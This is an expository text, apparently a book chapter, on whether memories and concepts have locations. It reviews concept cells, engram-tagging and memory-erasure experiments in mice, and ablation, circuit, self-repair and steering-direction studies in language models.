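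### Cells that respond to one person

Some evidence that a concept might have its own place in the brain comes from recordings of single neurons. Doctors sometimes place electrodes in the brains of people with epilepsy for several days to find where their seizures start. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues showed such patients pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects. One patient had a neuron in the hippocampus that responded to various photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to almost nothing else in the set. Another patient's neuron responded to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry, and also to her written name. Researchers now call these neurons concept cells.

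Other cells respond to kinds of meaning. In 2024 a group that included Fedorenko recorded single neurons in the left prefrontal cortex of people listening to sentences. Some neurons responded mainly to words from one area of meaning. Their activity also depended on the sentence, so words that sound the same but differ in meaning could affect them differently. According to Fedorenko, these cells were outside the language network.

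Concept cells belong to distributed representations rather than local ones, though each representation uses only a small fraction of the available cells. The electrodes picked up a few dozen of the hippocampus's many millions of neurons, and the researchers showed each patient only about a hundred pictures. If a single cell in the whole brain stood for Jennifer Aniston, they would almost certainly have missed it. Stephen Waydo and colleagues, including Quian Quiroga, quantified this argument in 2006. They estimated that each concept cell responds to roughly one in 200 of the things a person can recognise. For someone who can recognise 10,000 to 30,000 things, that comes to between 50 and 150 things per cell, and each thing would activate perhaps a million cells or more. Researchers later found that the cell that responded to Jennifer Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the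 television series *Friends*.

Even a cell that responded only to Jennifer Aniston would not necessarily store the brain's knowledge of her. To respond to her photograph, her drawing and her name, the cell must receive signals from areas that have already recognised a face or read a word. Much of the knowledge is therefore in the weights of the connections leading to the cell, and the cell's activity is the result. HM could not form lasting memories of new events after an operation removed much of his hippocampus on both sides, but he still knew words and recognised people who had become famous before the operation. This suggests that concept cells in the hippocampus help to form new memories involving a person or place, while older knowledge of that person or place survives elsewhere. Recordings show only when a cell is active, so they can't establish whether it stores a memory. To find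 that out, an experimenter has to silence or activate particular cells and see whether the memory disappears or returns.

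## Erasing and implanting memories in animals

In mice, researchers can silence, activate or kill chosen neurons and see what happens to a memory. They can pick out the neurons that were active while an animal learned something, often a small fraction of the cells in an area. Before they had these tools, researchers usually looked for an engram, the physical trace of a memory, by cutting out tissue and testing the animal again.

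### Lashley's rats

Starting in the 1920s, Karl Lashley removed part of the cortex from some rats before training them to run mazes for food, and from others after training, and counted their errors. Rats that had lost more cortex made more errors, especially in difficult mazes, but which part they had lost seemed to matter little.

W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate* describes two principles that Lashley drew from this. Equipotentiality means that when an injury destroys one part of an area, other parts can take over its function. Mass action means that performance on a complex task falls in proportion to the amount of damage. Lashley summed up 33 years of work in a 1950 review, "In Search of the Engram". A Macmillan psychology textbook quotes his joke that, on the evidence, "learning just is not possible". *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (Bruce,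 2001) reports that he concluded that memories are distributed within functional areas of the cortex, so he accepted that different areas do different jobs.

One objection is that a rat uses many senses in a maze. It can see the turns, smell the floor, feel the walls with its whiskers and keep track of its own movements. If each sense leaves its own memory in its own part of the cortex, a rat without its visual cortex could still rely on smell and touch, and a larger injury would remove more of these aids. Errors would then rise with the amount of damage even though each memory had a definite place. *How are memories stored* offers a similar explanation, that each part of the nervous system stores a memory of its own role.

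In 1943 Lashley reported that rats blinded before training still lost the maze habit when he destroyed their visual cortex, so the area must contribute something besides sight. But he had acknowledged that his comparison of different areas rested on few animals.

Lashley also could not have distinguished a memory that depends on a few cells scattered through an area from one that involves every cell there. In either case, removing a fifth of the area destroys about a fifth of the cells the memory depends on, wherever the surgeon cuts.

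### Tagging the cells that learn

Researchers can find scattered cells because a very active neuron switches on certain genes, including one called c-fos. They engineer mice in which c-fos also switches on an extra gene that a virus has delivered to the brain area of interest. The antibiotic doxycycline blocks the extra gene, so researchers keep the drug in the mice's food, remove it shortly before training and put it back afterwards. Only neurons that were active while the drug was absent make the extra gene's product, which tags them.

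If the product is a light-sensitive protein, the researchers can later make the tagged neurons fire by shining light into the brain through a fibre. Other proteins let them silence the neurons. The mice usually learn that a tone or a certain box comes with a mild electric shock. A mouse that remembers the shock freezes, and the researchers measure how much of the time it stays still. *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* (Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu, 2014) reviews how to use this method to test whether activating tagged cells is sufficient for recall. In the first such demonstration, in 2012, activating tagged cells in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, with light made mice freeze in a box where they had never had a shock.

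*Neuronal Activity at Synapse Resolution* explains that the method tags the whole of every neuron whose activity passes a threshold during the window. The tag therefore doesn't show which of the neuron's synapses, its junctions with other neurons, changed during the lesson. Synapse strengths are the brain's weights, so a tagged cell is only a rough guide to where the learning took place.

### Killing a fear

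In *Selective erasure of a fear memory*, Han, Kushner and colleagues (2009) chose which neurons to target before training mice to fear a sound. They used a virus to raise the level of a protein called CREB in some neurons of the lateral amygdala, an area mice need for this learning. *CREB and neuronal selection for memory trace* reports that neurons with extra CREB were about three times as likely as their neighbours to become part of the memory in normal mice, and ten times as likely in mice short of CREB. The virus in the erasure study also made the neurons vulnerable to diphtheria toxin, which ordinary mouse cells resist.

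After the mice had learned to fear a tone, the researchers gave them the toxin. The mice lost the fear and did not regain it. Killing a similar number of random neurons in the same area did not have this effect, so the effect depended on which cells died as well as how many, which mass action alone would not predict.

But a mouse that doesn't freeze may still have the memory. Yu Zhou and colleagues gave neurons extra CREB in the same way but silenced them temporarily instead of killing them. *The first two decades of CREB-memory research* reports that the mice showed less fear while the cells were silent and normal fear otherwise. Han and colleagues showed that the fear response depended permanently on the cells they killed, but other parts of the memory could have survived elsewhere in the brain. Killing a neuron is also a crude edit because it removes the neuron's contribution to every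 other memory.

### A shock that never happened there

In *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013) let mice explore a harmless box, A, while tagging the dentate gyrus cells that were active. The next day they shocked the mice in a different box, B, while using light to reactivate the tagged cells. When the mice returned to box A, they froze, although they had never been shocked there. They did not freeze more than usual in a third box, C.

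The first experiment compared eight of these mice with six whose tagged cells did not respond to light. A second compared 11 mice with control groups of 12 and nine. One of the control groups had light-sensitive cells but received no light during the shocks. Only the group of 11 froze more in box A. In yet another box, they froze for about 25 per cent of the time when the light was on. Mice also avoided one half of an enclosure if the researchers had used light to activate the cells tagged there while giving the shocks.

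The new memory interfered with a real one. In box B, where the shocks had actually happened, the mice froze less than mice shocked without the light. Ramirez and colleagues suggest that the two boxes competed for association with the shock, or that the light disturbed the mice's perception of box B.

The same procedure failed in CA1, another part of the hippocampus. Boxes A and C activated about 30 per cent of the same cells there, compared with about 1 per cent in the dentate gyrus. This overlap might explain the failure, but Ramirez and colleagues also suggest that CA1 relies more on the timing of activity, which regular flashes of light would not reproduce. An earlier group had reactivated cells across the whole forebrain for much longer, and their mice recalled the fear only when they were in the new box during the artificial activation.

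The mice had already formed a memory of box A, so the experimenters only had to link it to a shock. They didn't need to know how the cells represented the box. Dennett's surgeon had a harder task, because Tom had no memories of a brother to link. The tagged cells may not contain much of the memory. *The hippocampal engram maps experience but not place* (2018) suggests that engram cells in CA1 act as an index to a memory's content, which would then lie partly elsewhere.

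### One memory in many regions

To find out how widely a single memory is distributed, Roy, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed*, counted active neurons in 247 regions of the mouse brain. Seven mice stayed in their home cages, ten learned to fear a box, and nine recalled the fear a day after learning it. In 117 regions, both learning and recall activated more neurons than staying at home did. The researchers ranked these regions by an index:

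index = (learning − home cage) / (difference between learning and recall)

A region scores highly if learning activates it strongly and recall activates it to a similar degree, so a region that responds only to the shock scores low. In another nine mice, the researchers found 88 regions where recall reactivated the same cells as learning more often than expected by chance. These regions largely matched the high-scoring ones.

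The researchers then tagged cells in 12 regions and reactivated them with light, one region at a time, with 11 mice in each group. Reactivating the cells in any of nine regions made the mice freeze in a neutral box. Two of these regions, CA1 and part of the amygdala, were already known to hold engram cells, and the other seven were new. The light had no effect in the other three regions. Two were sensory areas that had failed the index test, so this was expected, but the third was a region of the thalamus that had passed it. Some of the untested regions among the 117 may therefore be false positives. The index could also miss regions whose engram cells respond to light but not to natural reminders.

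Roy and colleagues used a drug instead of light to activate the tagged cells in several regions together. Activating two regions produced more freezing than activating one, and three produced still more, about as much as a natural reminder did. Adding a fourth made no difference. Silencing the tagged cells in either CA1 or the amygdala weakened natural recall. Several regions could therefore each produce some recall when activated, but the others did not fully compensate when one was silenced.

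Lashley was right that a memory can involve much of the brain, but not every part equally. The nine regions may not all hold the same thing either, because a mouse might freeze whether light reactivates a memory of the box, a sense of danger or the command to stay still. Roy and colleagues think that one of the seven new regions, the periaqueductal grey in the midbrain, probably helps to carry out the freezing, although activating random cells there did not cause it. *Tissue clearing applications in memory engram research* notes that most engram studies examine only one region at a time, so researchers who report that a memory has gone have usually not looked for it elsewhere.

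### Two fears in the same cells

None of these experiments shows whether researchers could remove one memory from cells that also hold another. Abdou, Shehata and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Synapse-specific representation of the identity of overlapping memory engrams*. They taught mice to fear a 7 kHz tone and, five hours later, a 2 kHz tone. Each lesson was a single 30-second tone that ended with a two-second shock.

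The researchers chose the five-hour gap because memories that form within a few hours tend to share cells. In the lateral amygdala, most of the cells that took part in the first memory also took part in the second. In the auditory cortex, which sends signals about sounds to the amygdala, the two tones activated different cells. The two tones' signals therefore reached the shared amygdala cells through different synapses.

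The researchers first tried to erase one fear with drugs. Recalling a memory can make it briefly unstable, and neurons have to make new proteins to stabilise it again. Immediately after the mice heard one of the tones, the researchers injected the amygdala with anisomycin, which blocks protein production, and a peptide that speeds up autophagy, the process by which cells break down and recycle their own parts. One group of ten mice received the drugs after the 7 kHz tone and another ten after the 2 kHz tone. Each group lost the fear it had just recalled and kept the other. This double dissociation occurred even though the two memories were in largely the same cells and the drugs could reach all of those cells.

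For a more precise test, the researchers tagged cells in the auditory cortex and thalamus that were active during the 7 kHz lesson, and stopped the tagging before the 2 kHz lesson. The tag made the cells' fibres, which run to the amygdala, sensitive to light. The researchers then shone 900 flashes on the ends of these fibres at one per second, a rhythm that weakens synapses. Afterwards the mice froze less at the 7 kHz tone than untreated mice did, but just as much at the 2 kHz tone. Activating the weakened fibres directly also no longer caused fear. Each group had ten mice.

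They also tried the reverse. After erasing both fears with drugs, they used rapid bursts of light to strengthen just the synapses from the 7 kHz cells. Only fear of the 7 kHz tone increased. The bursts may have created a new fear instead of restoring the old one. Abdou's dissertation *The physiological determinant of the storage of memory trace identity*, which includes these experiments, describes giving the same bursts to other mice whose fear the drugs had erased. These mice froze slightly more, and the increase was about the same as in mice that had never learned to connect the tone with the shock. Abdou interpreted this as new learning.

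### Shared units, separate weights

These results show that two memories can share neurons and still be edited separately, but not that memories sharing synapses can be. In artificial-network terms, the two fears shared units but had largely separate weights. An amygdala cell can be modeled as an output unit that receives the input (1, 0) for the 7 kHz tone and (0, 1) for the 2 kHz tone, with weights (1, 1) after learning. Setting the first weight to zero removes the fear of the 7 kHz tone and leaves the fear of the 2 kHz tone intact. In the four-weight network described earlier, both patterns used every weight, so setting a weight to zero could not remove one pattern and leave the other intact.

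The two tones are nearly two octaves apart, and the researchers had confirmed that mice could easily distinguish them. If they had used tones of 7 and 7.5 kHz, many of the same auditory cells would probably have responded to both, and weakening those cells' synapses would probably have reduced the fear of both tones. Similar tones would be a better model of related concepts, such as chimpanzees and gorillas.

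Other work supports the distinction between sharing cells and sharing synapses. *The Quest for the Hippocampal Memory Engram* describes experiments in which researchers silenced the cells that two linked memories shared. This broke the link, so one memory no longer triggered the other, but the mice could still recall each memory separately.

The number of cells that two memories share also varies. In 2026, *The prefrontal cortex controls memory organization in the hippocampus* reported on mice that explored two boxes seven days apart. When the researchers switched off part of the prefrontal cortex during the second visit, the two memories shared more cells in CA1, but not in the other parts of the hippocampus they examined. How hard it is to separate two memories may therefore depend partly on activity elsewhere in the brain when the second one formed.

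### Was the memory gone?

Neuroscientists disagree about whether weakening synapses erases a memory or only makes it inaccessible. In *Engram cells retain memory under retrograde amnesia*, Ryan, Roy and colleagues (2015) used anisomycin to cause amnesia in mice. The engram cells lacked the extra synaptic strength that normally follows learning, yet the mice recalled a fear memory when light activated those cells. This suggested that strong synapses are necessary for retrieving a memory but not for storing it.

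Abdou and colleagues found the same thing with anisomycin alone, which only partly removed the fear. When they added the peptide, light on the tagged fibres no longer caused freezing, and the fear had not returned when they tested the mice again weeks later. They concluded that the earlier amnesia had been incomplete and that the memory was in the strength of the synapses. This is plausible, since light can drive cells harder than a tone and may get a response through synapses too weak for ordinary recall. But the result applies to one pathway into the amygdala, and other regions could still have held part of the memory.

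No other laboratory seems to have published a repeat of the two-tone experiment. The closest support comes from experiments on single memories. In 2014 Sadegh Nabavi and colleagues removed and restored a fear in rats by using light to weaken and strengthen synapses. Jin-Hee Han's laboratory later found that strengthening chosen synapses in the amygdala influenced which cells held a new fear, and that weakening the synapses again removed this effect. Abdou and colleagues have corrected their paper, which showed the same image twice by mistake, but the error did not affect the measurements.

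### From a tone to a concept

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew when the memory would form and could start tagging cells just beforehand. People learn about Paris from lessons, maps, films and conversations over many years, so there is no single occasion to tag the cells. An experimenter could instead tag the cells that are active when someone thinks of Paris, but those would probably include cells for France, cities and the Eiffel Tower.

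The fears were also new and had few connections with anything else the mice knew. Abdou and colleagues could check for damage by playing the other tone. They did not have to test much related knowledge, which freezing would not have measured anyway. Someone who removed "Paris" from a person's brain would have to test knowledge of France, of capital cities and of every trip the person had taken there, and would first have to decide which of these should change.

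## What happens when parts of a language model are disabled

Researchers can disable any unit in a language model, test the model on thousands of questions, and then restore it exactly. They can't do this with a patient or a mouse, so it should be much easier to find out whether an ability depends on a few parts of a model, and whether other abilities depend on the same parts. In practice, the answers have varied with how researchers choose the parts and how they disable them.

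### Zero, average or swap

The simplest way to disable a unit is zero ablation, which sets its activation to zero. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) warns that activations are rarely zero in normal use, so zeroing one can put the model into a state that never occurred in training. If performance then drops, the unit may have been important, or later layers may just be unable to handle the unusual input.

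Suppose a unit has an activation of 11 when the next verb should be plural and 9 when it should be singular. Setting it to zero removes the difference between plural and singular, but it also removes a constant 10 that other computations may rely on. Mean ablation sets the unit to its average, 10, which removes only that difference. Activation patching replaces the unit's activation with one from another text. While the model processes "The keys on the cabinet", the experimenter can insert the 9 from "The key on the cabinet" and check whether the model now gives "is" a higher probability than "are".

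Swapping keeps each activation realistic, but it tests only what differs between the two texts. If a unit has the same activation for both, perhaps because it responds to English text, the swap changes nothing, even if the model relies heavily on that unit. A result is therefore more convincing if more than one method supports it.

### A language network for models

In 2024 Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues adapted the localizer, a test neuroscientists use to find language areas in people, for language models. They gave models sentences and lists of non-words, and picked the units whose activations differed most between the two. These units predicted brain recordings better than random units, and setting them to zero made the models worse at language tasks. The researchers concluded that the units were the models' language network.

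Hanna and colleagues object that the test may have picked units merely because their activations are large. Some units have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer. Differences between large numbers tend to be large too, so a search for the biggest differences is likely to find these outliers. Models are also very sensitive to changes in these outliers, and storing their values less precisely can ruin a model's performance. Comparing the chosen units with random ones doesn't rule this explanation out, because a random sample would contain few outliers.

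In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested the method on other abilities in 11 language models and five models that also process images. To find units for reasoning about other people's beliefs, they compared ten stories about someone with a false belief with ten about an outdated photograph. To find units for mathematics, they compared hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. They then zeroed the 1 per cent of units that stood out most in each comparison.

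Zeroing the units that stood out most did no more damage than zeroing random units. On one set of mathematical problems, zeroing the units that stood out least did the most damage. On all three sets of questions about beliefs, zeroing the mathematics units hurt performance more than zeroing the belief units did.

The arithmetic stimuli involved only addition and subtraction, while the test problems also covered algebra and geometry, so models may have specialised units that this comparison missed. The study also didn't repeat the original test on language. But it gives good reason to doubt that a large difference in activation identifies the units a model needs.

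### A few weights that can break a whole model

In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) zeroed about 1 per cent of a model's weights, choosing those that mattered most across languages. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. In one model, perplexity rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million.

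A model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity equal to the size of its vocabulary, about 150,000 in this case. The damaged model did much worse than that, so it must have been giving extremely low probabilities to the right tokens.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) cites two studies in which disabling a handful of neurons reduced a model's output to repetitive noise. One possible cause is that models rescale the residual stream, dividing its values by a number proportional to their overall size. Suppose a stream has 100 values, of which one is 20 and the other 99 are each 1 or −1. Their overall size is √(400 + 99), or about 22.3. If disabling the neurons zeroes the large value, the overall size falls to about 9.9, so after rescaling, every other value is more than twice as large as it should be.

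All of a model's abilities depend on later layers reading the stream correctly, so disabling the weights that make this possible can damage every ability at once. An experimenter who tests only language will see that language is lost, but may miss the loss of arithmetic and factual recall. Similarly, removing a single transistor could stop every game on the simulated console described earlier, but this would not show that the transistor contained the games. To show that a part is specifically for language, researchers have to show that other abilities survive without it.

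Cui and colleagues interpret their result as evidence of a shared core for processing different languages. They also found that the damaged models' activations were 60 per cent worse at predicting the brain activity of people listening to a story, but a model damaged in some other way might do equally badly. Their milder lesions are more informative, because the model kept working when they zeroed weights that mattered especially for one language, and its predictions of brain activity worsened mainly for native speakers of that language.

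### Circuits for grammar and for reasoning

Hanna and colleagues used a stricter method. They treated a model as a set of components, its attention heads and MLP layers, joined by edges that carry one component's output to a later one. For each task they looked for a circuit, a small set of edges that can do the task almost as well as the whole model. To test a circuit, they swapped in activations from an altered text everywhere outside it and calculated

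F = (m_C − m₀) / (m − m₀)

Here m is the intact model's performance, m_C is its performance with only the circuit left, and m₀ is its performance on the altered text. The researchers added edges until F reached at least 0.85. This tests whether the circuit is sufficient, which disabling a part and measuring the drop in performance cannot do.

Researchers studied five models on ten tasks. Five tasks were about the form of language, such as choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet", or giving the plural of the invented word "trult". The other five required facts or reasoning, such as naming the capital of France or remembering which box contains an apple. The circuits for these tasks were small, and the one for verb agreement used 0.71 per cent of a model's edges on average.

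Hanna and colleagues found little overlap between the circuits for different language-form tasks, which is evidence against a single region for grammar. They measured overlap by dividing the number of edges two circuits shared by the total number of distinct edges in the two. The median was 0.15 for two language-form tasks and 0.11 for a language-form task and a reasoning task. Much of this overlap came from MLP layers, all of which appeared in every circuit. Circuits overlapped a lot only when the tasks were very similar, such as naming a country's capital and naming the country a capital belongs to, which scored 0.43.

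The researchers then tested each circuit on the other tasks, and the two kinds of task separated more clearly. A circuit for one language-form task recovered a median of 11 per cent of the model's performance on another such task. When the circuit and the task were of different kinds, the median was only 1 or 5 per cent, depending on which kind of task the circuit was built for. The separation was sharper when the researchers built circuits from whole components or single neurons instead of edges.

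Both results can be true because some edges matter much more than others. Suppose that two circuits have 100 edges each and share 20 of them, an overlap of 20/180, or 0.11. Each circuit will do the other's task fairly well if the shared edges have most of the effect on performance, and will fail at it if they have very little. Grammatical tasks thus seem to share some influential connections while differing in many minor ones. Still, 11 per cent is a small overlap, and most of the edges used for one grammatical task lie outside another's circuit. Sharing may be greater among closely related tasks, as *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports for different kinds of grammatical agreement.

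### The units and heads that matter most

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, the study of 46 tasks in six models, found a much clearer division by looking only at the most important units. The researchers wrote pairs of problems with different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =", and scored each unit by

(activation on the original − activation on the altered version) × gradient

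The gradient measures how much a small change in a unit's activation would affect the answer. On average, the top 0.1 per cent of units for two tasks overlapped by 12.9 per cent when the tasks were of the same kind and by 3.0 per cent when they were of different kinds.

They then disabled the top units for one task and tested the model on the others. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points on tasks of the same kind and 2.5 points on the rest. The separation was clearest for language, where disabling the units for one task lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than half a point elsewhere. Social reasoning was less distinct, with drops of 7.9 points on other social reasoning tasks and 2.0 points elsewhere.

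The main test swapped in activations from the altered problem, so it could have missed units that arithmetic needs but that have the same activation for both problems. However, mean and zero ablation gave similar results, so this is much stronger evidence for specialised units than the localizer studies provide. It doesn't contradict the low overlap that Hanna and colleagues found, because even two tasks of the same kind shared fewer than half of their top units. The circuits that Hanna and colleagues built from individual neurons also included a far larger share of the model, including many parts with little effect.

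Specialised units need not be close together. In the 46-task study, the units for different kinds of reasoning were mostly in the same middle and late layers. Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, found neurons associated with nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in all 32 layers of one model. A classifier could reliably predict which of these four kinds of word the model would choose next, based on which of the neurons contributed most to the choice.

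Attention heads can be specialised too. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, found that zeroing as few as five heads could lower a model's scores on a skill such as mathematics by up to 60 per cent, while largely sparing unrelated tasks. Large models can have thousands of heads, and testing them one at a time is slow. The researchers instead disabled many random groups of heads, measured each damaged model's score, and fitted the equation

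y = β₀ + Φx

Here y lists the scores, β₀ is the intact model's score, Φ records which heads were disabled in each test, and x holds the unknown effect of disabling each head. The fitting method favours solutions in which most effects are zero. If only k of N heads matter, the number of tests needed grows roughly as k log(N/k). In practice, the method needed up to 50 times fewer tests than a one-by-one search.

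The heads for a skill are necessary for it but not sufficient. When Bair and colleagues kept the heads for one skill and disabled most of the others, the model did poorly. They also found "universal heads", whose loss damaged many skills at once, so they are little help in locating any one skill. The method assumes that the effects of disabling several heads roughly add up. That fails if either of two heads can do the same job alone, so the method may work best for skills that have no such backup.

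### Damage that resembles aphasia

Damage can impair a model's language while sparing other abilities, so researchers have asked whether damaged models fail in the same ways as people with aphasia. *Language Impairment as a Lens* reports a search for damage that produces such failures. The researchers trained a classifier, mainly on transcripts of patients and healthy people, to recognise normal speech, several types of aphasia, and "model scrambles", the loops and stray symbols that broken models produce.

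The researchers then asked each model to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. For each target (Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia or aphasia of any type), the search disabled one attention head at a time and ranked the heads by how closely the model's output resembled the target. It then disabled heads in that order until the classifier gave the target a probability above one half, and restored any that were not needed. Across seven models, two tasks and three targets, the search succeeded in 38 of 42 cases. Methods that did not use the classifier to guide the search succeeded in at most ten. With 101 heads disabled, one model still replied that it knew the Cinderella story, but its attempt to tell it began "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me."

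A model has so many possible combinations of heads that a search may well find one that satisfies the classifier, even if those heads have no common function. Experts agreed with the classifier on 90 per cent of the answers, so the resemblance is real. But other results count against a separate circuit for each type of aphasia. The sets of heads for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia overlapped by a median of 54 per cent of the smaller set, about three times the overlap expected by chance. Heads that made an answer more like one type when disabled usually made it more like the other type too.

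The type of aphasia also did not carry over to other prompts, whereas a patient with Broca's aphasia has it when talking about any subject, not only Cinderella. Models with Broca or Wernicke lesions gave 184 scored answers to new prompts, and only one showed the intended type, although their language was clearly worse overall.

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, did not search for a match. They zeroed between a quarter and all of the weights in one part of one layer at a time, in five small models, and collected 112,426 outputs. Another AI model checked these for symptoms of aphasia, along with 6,000 transcripts of human speech, five-sixths of them from patients. The mix of symptoms was very different:

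| Symptom | Human transcripts | Damaged models |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning unclear | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |
| Off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |

Symptoms also occur in different combinations in human and model texts. In a smaller set labelled by experts, 50 of 306 human texts fitted a classical type of aphasia, compared with none of 255 model texts. Setting weights to their averages instead of zero gave similar results. Making the models always choose the most probable next token may cause some of the repetition, but it would not explain why they so rarely had trouble finding words.

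Damaged models resemble patients more closely in a simpler task, naming pictures. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) reports that damaging a model that can process images reproduced the errors stroke survivors make, including the full error profiles of individual patients. The main exception was wrong words that sound like the right one, which the model produced much less often. But picture naming allows only a few kinds of error, and the researchers could search many lesions for one that matched a given patient. Storytelling can go wrong in many more ways, so a close match there, which Roll and colleagues did not find, would be better evidence that models and brains are organised alike.

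### Removing Chinese and keeping English

If a model stored Chinese and English separately, researchers should be able to disable either language without harming the other. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, tried this in 17 models as part of a wider audit of supposed similarities between models and brains. They ranked neurons by their importance for each language, using activation multiplied by gradient, and zeroed the highest-ranking ones. They then measured how much worse the model became at predicting text in each language.

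Disabling the Chinese neurons hurt performance in Chinese significantly more than in English in all 17 models. Disabling the English neurons had the reverse effect in only five, so only those five showed a full double dissociation. Wu and colleagues then re-ranked the neurons in nine models by how much more strongly they responded to one language than to the other. With this ranking, disabling each language's neurons hurt that language significantly more than the other in seven of the nine models. The two rankings pick out different neurons because a neuron can respond selectively to a language without being necessary for processing it.

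A combined test was positive in every model, but it is easier to pass. It adds the extra harm that the Chinese lesion does to Chinese to the extra harm that the English lesion does to English. In one Llama model these figures were 8.8 and −4.2, so the total was positive even though the English lesion had, if anything, hurt Chinese more, with the second figure too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The audit supports the conclusion that models have some language-specific parts. It doesn't show that one can generally remove English and keep Chinese, or that Chinese is more localised than English.

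### When other parts make up for the damage

Disabling a part sometimes does little harm because other parts compensate. Researchers first noticed this self-repair in GPT-2 Small, where backup heads supplied a missing name when researchers disabled the usual head. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that whole attention layers can also compensate. When researchers disabled one while a model was recalling facts, another layer's effect increased. This was surprising because nobody disables layers in ordinary use, so the capacity to compensate looks like a waste of weights.

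Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for individual heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the score of the correct next token. They defined

self-repair = change in the token's score − change in the head's direct effect

Self-repair is the part of a disabled head's contribution that the rest of the model makes up for. If a head normally adds 0.5 to the score but disabling it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed some self-repair. It was incomplete on average and varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

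Some of this compensation comes from rescaling rather than a backup head, because the model divides the residual stream by its length before computing scores. Suppose the correct token has a score of 10, of which one head contributes 0.5, and disabling that head shortens the stream from 100 to 98. The remaining 9.5 becomes 9.5 × 100/98, or about 9.7, so the score falls by only 0.3. If the stream had shrunk to 94, the score would have risen to about 10.1. Zero ablation is especially likely to shorten the stream, so it can make a useful head look harmful. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30 per cent of self-repair.

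Rushing and Nanda traced another part of self-repair to MLP neurons that normally cancel some of what earlier components have written. When an attention head is disabled, these neurons have less to cancel. Neither this process nor the previous one requires a second copy of the information, so self-repair alone doesn't show that a model has stored a concept twice. Rushing and Nanda also suggest, more speculatively, that each layer improves on the prediction so far, in which case later layers would do more when earlier ones have done less.

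Because of self-repair, a part may be important even if disabling it has little effect. When Roll and colleagues disabled parts of single layers in a model with seven billion weights, they detected no symptoms, but they did when they damaged several layers at once. Disabling more parts together can reveal backups, but it also takes the model further from any state that occurred in training, so it becomes harder to tell whether the model has lost a particular ability or is broken more generally.

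## Reading concepts from activations and steering them

Disabling units is a clumsy way to look for a concept that many units share. A researcher can instead look for a direction, which is a list of numbers giving how much each unit's activation rises or falls when the concept is present. Directions are the best evidence that concepts in language models have a location. A concept spread over thousands of units can still be easy to find as a direction, because one list describes it.

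### A direction through four units

Suppose a layer has four units, and a researcher records their activations for six texts, three of which are about Paris.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Units 1 + 2 − 3 − 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other text A | 2 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Other text B | 8 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Other text C | 5 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Paris text A | 4 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Paris text B | 8 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
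| Paris text C | 6 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

No single unit separates the two groups. Unit 1, for instance, has an activation of 8 for one text about Paris and for one about something else. But the average activations are (6, 6, 3, 5) for the Paris texts and (5, 5, 4, 6) for the others, and subtracting the second from the first gives the direction

d = (1, 1, −1, −1)

To read the concept, the researcher multiplies each activation by the matching number in d and adds the results. The total, in the last column, is 4 for every Paris text and 0 for every other text. The variation that hid the concept in each unit cancels out in this sum.

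The same direction can also steer the model. Adding d to the activations for other text A gives (3, 9, 5, 3), which scores 4, like a text about Paris, although no unit changes by more than 1. Getting the same score for other text B by changing only unit 1 would mean raising that unit from 8 to 12. This is far above its value for any of the six texts, and later layers might not process it correctly.

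In a real model, the other variation cancels only partly. The averages also reflect anything else the chosen texts have in common. If most of the Paris texts are about holidays, the direction will partly represent holidays.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features as directions. Early evidence came from a 2013 study of word vectors, in which the vector for "queen" was close to the vector for "king" plus a direction from male to female. Methods for steering models usually assume the hypothesis, as *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) acknowledges.

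*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always say that a counterexample wasn't one of the features they meant. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and texts for every claim.

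A model trained on records of the board game Othello shows how much the choice of feature matters. Researchers could read the board accurately by looking for a direction in the model's activations that separated the current player's pieces from the opponent's, which gave the right answer 99 per cent of the time. Looking for a direction that separated black pieces from white ones gave the right colour only 62 to 75 per cent of the time.

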